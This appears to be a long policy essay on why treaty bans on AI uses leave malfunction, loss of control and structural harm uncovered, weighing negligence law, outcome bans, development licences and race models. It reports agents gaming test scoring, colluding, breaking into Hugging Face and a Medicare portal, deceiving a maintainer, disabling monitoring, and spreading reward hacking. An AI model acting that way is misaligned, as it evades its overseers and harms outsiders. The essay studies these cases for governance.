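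Private criminals may also escape punishment. If a fraudster works under a false name in a country that will not extradite him, the chance of punishment can be close to zero even when the crime is known. A €35 million fine means little to someone who owns €5,000. Prison might deter him, but only if the police can arrest him. In these cases, AI systems that refuse requests and providers that close accounts do more than the threat of a penalty, because they make the crime slower and more expensive wherever the criminal lives.

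Those measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. If the developer has published the weights, people can run the model on their own computers and remove its refusals, and the developer has no account to close. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and notes that nobody has found a way to verify that every copy of a model has been deleted. The ban still applies to people who use such a model, but investigators lose one of their main sources of evidence.

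A closed model's abilities can also spread. Anthropic warns that a model trained on exchanges with Claude can acquire dangerous abilities without acquiring Claude's safeguards. It attributes more than 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026 to a copying campaign by Alibaba.

For some kinds of harm, deterring most offenders is not enough. A ban that stops nine fraudsters out of ten prevents most of the fraud, and some of the remaining victims may get their money back. If ten groups want to release an engineered virus and the ban deters nine, the last one could still start a pandemic. If its members expect to die in the attack, no penalty would deter them. Anderljung and Hazell think the authorities should ideally step in while a chemical attack is still being planned. They would also restrict access to the capability when the possible harm is this large and later measures are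 too weak, even though this will hinder some legitimate users.

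## Why bans on uses leave malfunction and loss of control largely uncovered

The threat of punishment can deter people who are deciding whether to do harm, but people who cause accidents have made no such decision and are often using AI for something everyone would allow. Baker saw this as the main limit of a treaty that bans uses. His 2024 example of a malfunction that had already happened was a chatbot making things up. By the summer of 2026, AI agents were breaking into other organisations' computers when they were supposed to be taking tests or doing research.

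### The argument in four steps

1. A ban on a use applies only when someone uses an AI system for a forbidden purpose or in a forbidden application.
2. An AI system can malfunction or escape its operators' control in a permitted application.
3. It can also do so during training or testing, before it has any end use.
4. Everyone can therefore obey every ban, and the harm can still happen.

Suppose a treaty forbids using AI to make nerve agents, attack computer networks or launch nuclear weapons. An electricity company uses an AI system to balance supply and demand, which the treaty allows. If the system misreads a faulty sensor and cuts off power to a city, neither the company nor its government has broken any of the bans.

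Bans do prevent some accidents, because people who give up a dangerous activity can't have accidents while doing it. But obeying the bans is not enough to prevent all accidents, because some happen during permitted activities. How much this matters depends on how many of those accidents are serious.

Step 1 follows from the definition of a ban on uses, so anyone who rejects it is proposing a different kind of rule. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about how AI systems behave, and three incidents in 2026 provide evidence for them.

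### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

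The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to trick the scoring software. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions. These were so long that METR relied heavily on AI tools to analyse them, and it warns that the tools were often unreliable.

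A treaty might well ban the use of AI for cyberattacks, but OpenAI was using the agents to measure its models' hacking ability, and nobody has accused its staff of ordering the attack. A ban on using AI to break into any software at all would have covered the test. It would also have stopped developers and governments from finding out which models are dangerous, so most drafters would make an exception for testing.

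Existing law also covers this case poorly. The main American hacking offence applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models apply once a provider places one on the EU market, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal prototype "not intended for release".

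### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

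The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage.

Australian officials heard about the breach very late. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff there did not notice the message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

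A ban on harmful uses would not plausibly cover research into medical spending, which students, journalists and health ministries do routinely. The agent had only been asked for research, so nobody appears to have intended a break-in.

*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, discusses how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply when an AI agent accesses a system without authorisation. Both leave gaps. The basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Privacy law protects personal information, which the agent in this case apparently did not reach. The government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

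### Nineteen events in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models partly to find out whether criminals could misuse them for cyberattacks. In one such test, described in its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do.

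In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

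AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but judged that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it. Some agents had received faulty instructions that led them to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. Others broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI does not know how likely such behaviour is outside tests, or how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

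AISI was using the models for safety testing, which a sensible treaty would permit, and did not intend to attack anyone. The accident resulted from a measure against misuse, and the organisation responsible was part of a government that might itself be a party to the treaty. The agents violated the terms of service of GitHub, which hosted the software project, but Britain's basic hacking offence requires intent. The most relevant rules were AISI's own security procedures, which it is now tightening.

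These three cases support step 2 or step 3, but they cannot show how common such accidents are. Two came from hacking tests under unusual conditions, and the direct damage in the Medicare case was minor. Still, the cases show that an AI system can take harmful action against outsiders even when the people running it have a lawful purpose.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can sometimes act where no ban applies. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards or oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI learned of the attack days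 later, from Hugging Face. According to Bonta, it has also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta objects to stories about "rogue" AI because they draw attention away from the people who took the risk. Krueger objects to the word "accident" for much the same reason.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. But if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI had reason to expect it, so this defence may help the state show that the attack was foreseeable.

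#### Carelessness as a legal test

Bonta's account of the facts resembles a case for negligence, the area of law that deals with carelessness. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as an inequality. Someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose better monitoring of a test would cost $2 million and remove a 5% chance of a break-in that would cause $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so a developer that skips the monitoring is negligent. If the damage would be only $10 million, the expected loss is $500,000 and the developer may reasonably skip it.

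California is suing under state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than for negligence. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public. While a negligence claim usually compensates a victim for harm already done, a nuisance claim lets the state ask a judge to stop a continuing danger, so it fits a case where a company's agents keep escaping but have not yet caused much damage. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the conduct. The unfair competition claim also relies on safety statements that he considers misleading, and that part would be harder to bring against a developer that had made no promises about safety.

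The suit is consistent with all four steps of the argument and relies on another body of law to fill the gap. It can cover testing, and it does not depend on legislators having predicted the accident. But the case is only weeks old, and a court may reject it. A foreign government harmed by the same company might struggle to get an American court to hear its claim or enforce a judgment from its own courts. The developer also holds most of the evidence, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding much of what his office requested.

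Lawsuits also work poorly when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Four advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over autonomous attacks. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a company worth $500 billion risks causing $5 trillion of harm, it can lose at most a tenth of what others would lose, so its financial reason to take precautions is about a tenth as strong as it should be.

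### What other rules would have covered

There are several ways to extend a treaty beyond bans on purposes. The table applies them to the three incidents.

| Rule | Step it challenges | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for listed high-risk uses | Step 1: rules can also cover permitted uses | No, because testing is exempt | No, because the use is unlisted | No, because testing is exempt |
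| Keeping AI out of critical systems | Step 2: fewer permitted uses could end in disaster | No | No, because the agent came from outside | No |
| Banning break-ins by AI, whatever the intent | Step 1: a ban need not depend on purpose | Yes | Yes | Only if it covers attempts |
| Safety rules for each application | Step 3: serious harm will appear in some application | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

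#### Safety duties on permitted uses

A use-based treaty could include conditions as well as bans, like the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties would help with the power cut, because the Act lists safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. A supplier whose system counted as one would have to test how it handled a faulty sensor. Such conditions can prevent many ordinary malfunctions, provided legislators have listed the use.

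None of the three incidents involved a listed use, and the Act exempts most testing before a product reaches the market. A treaty could fill this gap by listing another use, such as letting an AI agent act on the open internet without supervision. The conditions might resemble the changes AISI is making to its own tests: restricting internet access, monitoring agents while they run, and designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions.

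Such a rule could have covered all three incidents. But it depends on how people run an agent, not on what they use it for, so it would apply to an agent booking flights as much as to one taking a hacking test. It therefore departs somewhat from use-based control. It would also cover a huge number of ordinary businesses unless the parties limited it to the most capable models, in which case they would have to agree on how to measure capability.

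#### Keeping AI out of critical systems

Another approach is to keep AI out of places where a failure would be disastrous, as the American and Chinese pledge on nuclear launch decisions does. This is the best answer to step 2 for the systems it covers, because nobody has to predict how the AI might fail and the rule protects equally well against a malfunction, a careless operator and a saboteur.

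The Medicare breach shows a limit of this approach. OpenAI's agent reached the portal over the internet while doing a job for someone else, and nobody had installed it in Australia's health system. A rule that bans hospitals, power companies and armies from installing AI does not stop an agent from breaking in, so they would still need strong security. Exclusion therefore works best for systems with few connections to the outside world.

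A country that bans AI from a task also gives up the benefits of using it there. An AI system that balances an electricity grid, for example, may prevent more power cuts than it causes. Governments will probably accept this loss for the decision to launch nuclear weapons, where a mistake could kill millions and they see little to gain from using a machine. They are less likely to accept it for electricity, banking or medicine.

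#### Bans on outcomes

A treaty can also forbid a result regardless of anyone's purpose. It might require each government to ensure that no AI system run from its territory gets into another country's computers without permission. The Medicare breach would then put the United States in violation even though no American intended it. National laws could also treat an agent's actions as those of the company running it, much as many legal systems make employers pay for harm their employees cause in the course of their work.

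Space law offers a precedent for this. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The Soviet Union later agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

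Step 1 does not hold for a ban on outcomes, which covers accidents better than any other rule in the table. Such a ban can also prevent harm, because a developer that expects a penalty for every break-in has a reason to be more careful. The deterrence condition still applies, so the penalty deters little if nobody is likely to discover the breach. A rule that applies only after harm would also have missed the most serious attempts by AISI's agents, because those attempts failed. Extending the rule to attempts would help, but officials would then need to learn about failures that leave no victim.

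Strict penalties may also discourage companies from searching thoroughly for problems. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI searched its old records and reported what it found. When METR wrote its report, it took into account that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions. A treaty could reduce this problem with lower penalties for prompt disclosure and a separate, heavier penalty for concealment.

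Neither a lawsuit nor the penalty for violating an outcome ban could make up for the largest accidents, such as an AI system permanently escaping control or killing a large part of the population.

### Should each industry handle its own accidents?

Some people think regulators can manage accidents in each application of AI, without general rules for the models. France, Germany and Italy argued much the same in 2023. Schwab and colleagues discuss a more recent version of this argument from Anton Leicht, whose reasons are mostly political. Leicht thinks countries without leading AI developers have little power over how companies build models and can achieve more by governing how people deploy them.

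This approach has strengths. A model that gets one answer in a hundred wrong is acceptable for recommending films but not for calculating drug doses, so judging an error rate requires knowing the application. Medical regulators already know how to run trials, investigate deaths and withdraw products, and aviation authorities have spent decades learning from crashes. A single AI regulator would have to learn all this from scratch. For a diagnostic tool that only reads X-rays, the medical regulator is probably the right one.

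A general-purpose agent is harder to assign to a regulator. The Medicare agent began with a research task and ended up inside a government computer system. The advocacy groups' complaint attributes other incidents to autonomous agents, including an attempt to hack a New Mexico university's digital library and a false report to the police in Philadelphia. A regulator for library software could not reasonably have tested every agent that might attack a library.

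Similar failures can also appear in many applications at once. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training, that every system built on it inherits them, and that no single application reveals them all. If 1,000 companies build products on a model that tends to exceed its instructions on difficult tasks, each regulator may see a few odd incidents and treat them as local faults. Only the developer, which may be in another country, can retrain the model.

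The regulators best placed to see the wider pattern often have little power to act on it. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the authority to act on their findings. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

Rules for applications and rules for models therefore address different risks. A hospital regulator can decide how accurate a diagnostic tool must be, but someone else has to check whether the underlying model will stay within its instructions.

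### Developers' own use of AI

The largest remaining gap is what AI companies do with their own models. Internal agents may be more capable than anything on sale and have weaker safeguards, as the Medicare agent did. They may also work close to the systems that are supposed to control them. Boone reports that, according to the California suit, OpenAI disclosed in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. According to the attorney general's complaint, experimental agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

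Almost any list of banned uses would leave a company free to use such agents for ordinary work, such as writing code and running experiments. A ban on deploying dangerous AI might not cover this work either, if "deploying" means offering a model to customers. The preamble to the EU AI Act says the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes, unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

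California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But as enacted, the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but the Hugging Face attack might not meet either test.

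Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared this law with the EU's and found no way in either to count related incidents together when each is below the reporting threshold. A company could therefore lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report it, as long as each incident stayed below the threshold.

A treaty could try to ban the most dangerous internal uses, for example by forbidding companies to let AI systems design and train their successors without human approval at each stage. This would cover one of the most feared routes to loss of control. Although worded as a ban on a use, it would in practice control development, because it would restrict how companies build AI, whatever the new model was for. To enforce it, inspectors would need to see what happens inside the laboratory before there is a product.

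## Why bans on uses leave structural harm largely uncovered

A developer may release an AI model before finishing its safety tests because it is careless, or because it fears that a rival will release first. In the second case, more careful managers would face the same pressure. When many lawful and reasonable choices add up to structural harm in this way, a ban on uses may have no act to forbid.

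### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B compete for a market worth $100 billion in profits. Each can test its next model fully or cut testing short and release sooner. If both make the same choice, they split the profits equally. If only one cuts testing short, it earns $80 billion and the other earns $20 billion. Each developer that cuts testing short adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits.

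A firm that cuts testing alone therefore expects 90% of $80 billion, or $72 billion. The table gives expected profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| **A cuts testing** | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |

If B tests fully, A earns $72 billion by cutting and $50 billion by testing. If B cuts, A earns $40 billion by cutting and $18 billion by testing. Cutting is worth an extra $22 billion to A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut and expect $40 billion each, although they would get $50 billion each if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table also leaves out what a disaster would cost everyone else.

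Suppose a treaty forbids using AI to build nerve agents, attack computer networks or launch nuclear weapons. Neither developer planned to sell products for these purposes, so every number in the table stays the same. Even if the bans shrank the firms' market by a tenth, every number would shrink by a tenth and cutting would still pay.

A penalty for skipping tests would change the choice if its expected cost exceeded $22 billion. If regulators caught half of all offenders, the fine would have to exceed $44 billion. Such a rule would control AI development rather than use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

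Governments could also reduce the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that AI development need not be an arms race if institutions favour cooperation, and mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more widely. If firms had to give away everything they earned above $50 billion, a firm that cut testing while its rival kept testing would earn only $45 billion on average, less than if it had tested too. A firm that expected its rival to cut testing would still do better by cutting it as well, so each would need to trust the other to test. That is an easier problem than the original one.

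### How much danger it takes to stop a race

Even though a disaster would ruin the firms in the table too, their profits make cutting worthwhile as long as each firm's cut adds less than 37.5 percentage points to the risk. If each cut added 37 points, two firms that cared only about profit would still race, with a 74% chance of disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied an early version of this problem with any number of teams. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If no team knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster is

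1 − μ / (e × n), or zero if this is negative,

where n is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, and e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If two teams have half as much enmity, it falls to zero.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed, and a firm that gets ahead of it exposes both to disaster. A unit of progress raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. In the simplest case, where the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the firms can both keep to the safe pace only if

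yearly risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β).

Suppose safety advances at half of top speed, α is 10% and β is 6%. If the risk is below 2% a year, the firms race. Between 2% and 5%, each may hold back because it knows that breaking away would make the other race too. This works only if the other firm would find out soon enough, so secret internal models make restraint harder. Once the risk reaches 5% a year, restraint can last no matter how long the firms hide their progress.

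Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take *more* risks when they know each other's capabilities. In their model each team chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close only adds pressure. Real developers can watch their rivals and respond, so the newer result is a better guide for a treaty. It suggests that inspections could help even without a penalty, by showing each firm that the other has not pulled ahead.

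People do not always behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a race game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves increased the player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafely. Participants were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. These last two comparisons were not planned in advance, and the game included no disaster that would harm both players, so the experiment is only suggestive, but it gives a reason not to rely on penalties alone.

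AI companies describe their own situation in similar terms. Anthropic had promised to stop training if its models' abilities got too far ahead of its safety measures, but it dropped the pledge, partly because competitors were not slowing down, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The payoff table shows that this argument can be true, although it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made the same point about competitive pressure in a petition asking Washington to support an international framework, according to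 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Three harms and the uses behind them

Racing between developers is only one structural problem. For a ban to prevent another structural harm, the treaty's drafters would have to find a use of AI without which the harm would not occur.

#### Faster military decisions

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could weaken deterrence by helping one state track another's missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons might then strike first in a crisis, even if it had only defensive aims, and the resulting war might not involve any AI.

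This danger comes from using AI to analyze sonar, satellite and radar data. Navies have good reasons to do this, such as protecting their own ships, and the software that finds nuclear-armed submarines also finds other submarines. A treaty could forbid tracking nuclear-armed submarines, but other states would struggle to verify compliance.

Speed creates a similar pressure. If one country's AI can plan a strike in two minutes instead of twenty, its rival has 18 fewer minutes to react and a reason to automate too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". If both sides think this way, the suspicion that the other is automating may be enough to start a race. The American and Chinese pledge on nuclear launch keeps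 a human in charge of the final decision, but it does not give that person more time to decide.

#### Entry-level work

Suppose 1,000 accounting firms each hire two trainees a year. AI software starts doing half of the trainees' work, so each firm hires only one. There are then 1,000 fewer trainee jobs a year, and years later the profession has fewer experienced accountants to check the software. A firm that kept hiring two would pay to train people its competitors could then recruit.

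No treaty would ban using AI for bookkeeping. A ban on replacing trainees with AI would have to distinguish replacing them from helping them, and a firm could avoid it by not advertising the second job.

The evidence that AI is causing this harm is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure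 to AI.

Even if AI turns out to be the main cause, the usual remedies are economic. Axios reports that Anthropic has proposed wage insurance, tax incentives, capital accounts and a larger safety net. These would compensate workers or change what employers gain from replacing them, without forbidding any use of AI.

#### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. People influence governments and markets partly through votes and purchases, and partly because states need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. If AI does most of the work people do now, leaders have less reason to care what people want. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

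Each step toward structural harm may look sensible. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because competitors that do so have lower costs. A ministry uses AI to draft regulations faster, then needs AI to explain them. Using the state to fix the economy could make matters worse, because citizens who live on government payments have less power over the government than citizens who fund it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose some rules on how AI is used, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI's autonomy in certain fields and restricting its ownership of assets. They expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that do not.

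Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such forecasts leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but people who feel threatened also organise, protest and change the law. This is a fair criticism of the claim that people will drift into powerlessness, which Kulveit and colleagues support with reasoning rather than measurements. But resistance will not necessarily produce a useful ban. The EU banned nudification tools within a year because the public could see the victims and name the product, whereas there is no comparable victim or product when a ministry routinely drafts regulations with AI.

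### Cheating that spreads among agents

Harm can also come from AI agents influencing one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

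When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that just returned the answer the test expected. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read each other's earlier submissions, which an automated check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, with no labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

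The results also give some reasons for optimism. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

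Similar behaviour has appeared without a planted cheater. Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures. tbreak reports that after one agent found a flaw in the proof checker, fake solutions spread to the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Other agents noticed and complained, but Vaid notes that they lacked the tools to stop the cheating.

Writing software and proving theorems are lawful uses, so a list of banned uses would not cover teams of agents that cheat at them. Testing each agent separately could also miss the cheating, since Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents' warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. A regulator could make these steps a safety duty for companies that run teams of agents, but could not write them as a ban on a use.

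### When a ban on a use changes the incentives

Some bans on uses do reduce structural risk. In a military race, competition may tempt states to use AI in a harmful way, and a mutual ban can then remove that option. In the race between developers, the temptation is to cut testing, which a ban on uses doesn't cover because it is not an end use.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles. A country with a strong defence might have thought it could attack and survive the retaliation, so its rival would have built more missiles to get through that defence. Limiting both countries' defences removed that reason to build more missiles, while rockets and radars stayed legal. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

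Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons could be a similar case. A government might automate its response because it fears that an automated enemy would act first. If both sides give up the option and each believes the other has done so, neither needs to automate to match the other.

Bans on mass surveillance can limit the concentration of power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have always depended on police and soldiers who might refuse orders, and have had to fear protests. AI that monitors everyone and predicts unrest would weaken both checks. A ban would help preserve them, and a country's citizens would benefit even if its neighbours did not join the ban.

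A ban on a use is likely to change incentives when three conditions hold:

- drafters can define the use and others can recognise it;
- the use drives the harm, so that rivals cannot cause the same harm another way;
- the ban applies to every important rival.

| Use | Recognisable? | Drives the harm? | Can a ban cover all rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Easy to define, hard to verify | Partly, since faster planning also adds pressure | Possibly, with nine nuclear-armed states |
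| AI tracking of nuclear-armed submarines | Hardly, because it resembles other naval work | Yes, along with better sensors | Possibly, but cheating would be hard to detect |
| Mass surveillance of citizens | Often, because it needs cameras, data and staff | Yes, for this route to concentrated power | Yes, within one country |
| Replacing trainees with AI | No | Uncertain | No, with millions of employers |
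| Letting AI make business decisions | Rarely | Only in combination with many other uses | No, for the same reason |

The rivals can also be companies. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI and Google were said to be negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A ban therefore has to bind every supplier. But a government that wants mass surveillance would first have to agree to the ban, and both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty make exceptions for national security.

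### Is "structural" too loose a word for law?

A judge needs to know who did what, but the term "structural risk" specifies neither an actor nor an act. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that a category of risks with mainly structural causes would have vague boundaries. A treaty against "AI that destabilises society" would be as open to abuse as one against "harmful purposes".

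Researchers have tried to define structural harm more precisely. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, separates structural causes, causes within AI systems and harmful feedback loops. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the gradual loss of control as an unintentional, non-linear process involving many agents, in which small disruptions can build up until one event triggers a catastrophe. These descriptions help analysts compare risks, but a prosecutor could not build a case on them.

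The objection is right about the wording of a treaty, but it does not rule out dealing with structural harm through law. A fisheries agreement can set a catch limit for each country, which inspectors can check by weighing the fish, without defining the incentives that lead to overfishing. Governments do the structural analysis earlier, when they decide what to limit. If the harm would continue after one company improved its behaviour, they should look for a rule that changes every competitor's choice at once. In the developers' race, that rule would prohibit releasing a model without the required tests. An inspector could check compliance without knowing how any customer planned to use the model.

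## What controls on development and computing power would add

A rule against releasing an untested model is a development control. It can prevent harms that no list of banned uses covers, because it applies before the model has any customers and regardless of the model's purpose. OpenAI's agents were not being used for a banned purpose when they attacked Hugging Face, but the company had trained their underlying model on a large number of chips, and a government could have set conditions on that training.

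Development rules also leave regulators with fewer people to watch. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, put the cost of the computing power for many of the most advanced AI projects at around $100 million, while a single use of a model might cost a few cents. A regulator can keep track of the companies able to spend $100 million, but not of everyone who can use a model. Acting at the development stage also leaves later chances to catch harmful uses that the development rules fail to prevent.

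Proposals for such rules range from compulsory testing to a halt that could last decades.

### Tests and licences for large models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let developers build very large models only under supervision. It would ideally cover armies as well as companies. Once a training run passed an agreed amount of computing power, public bodies such as Britain's AISI would examine the model at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings as well as its answers. The developer would have to convince them that the risks from misuse, malfunction and loss of control were acceptable. If the developer failed to do so, its government would have to make it pause.

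Other auditors would check how well the developer guards its model against theft and how it manages risk. Cloud companies would report how much computing power each customer uses, so that a developer could not escape the rules by renting chips.

Scholefield and colleagues would let the public testing bodies set the threshold. The earlier proposals they reviewed set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would need approval under a threshold of 10²⁴, but not under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

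A treaty like this would help with two problems that bans on uses do not solve. If a model tends to exceed its instructions, one evaluator could find the fault before 1,000 companies build products on the model. If no developer can sell an untested model, developers A and B have much less reason to race. The proposal does not cover job losses or inequality, which Scholefield and colleagues leave out because the measures they reviewed do not directly apply to them.

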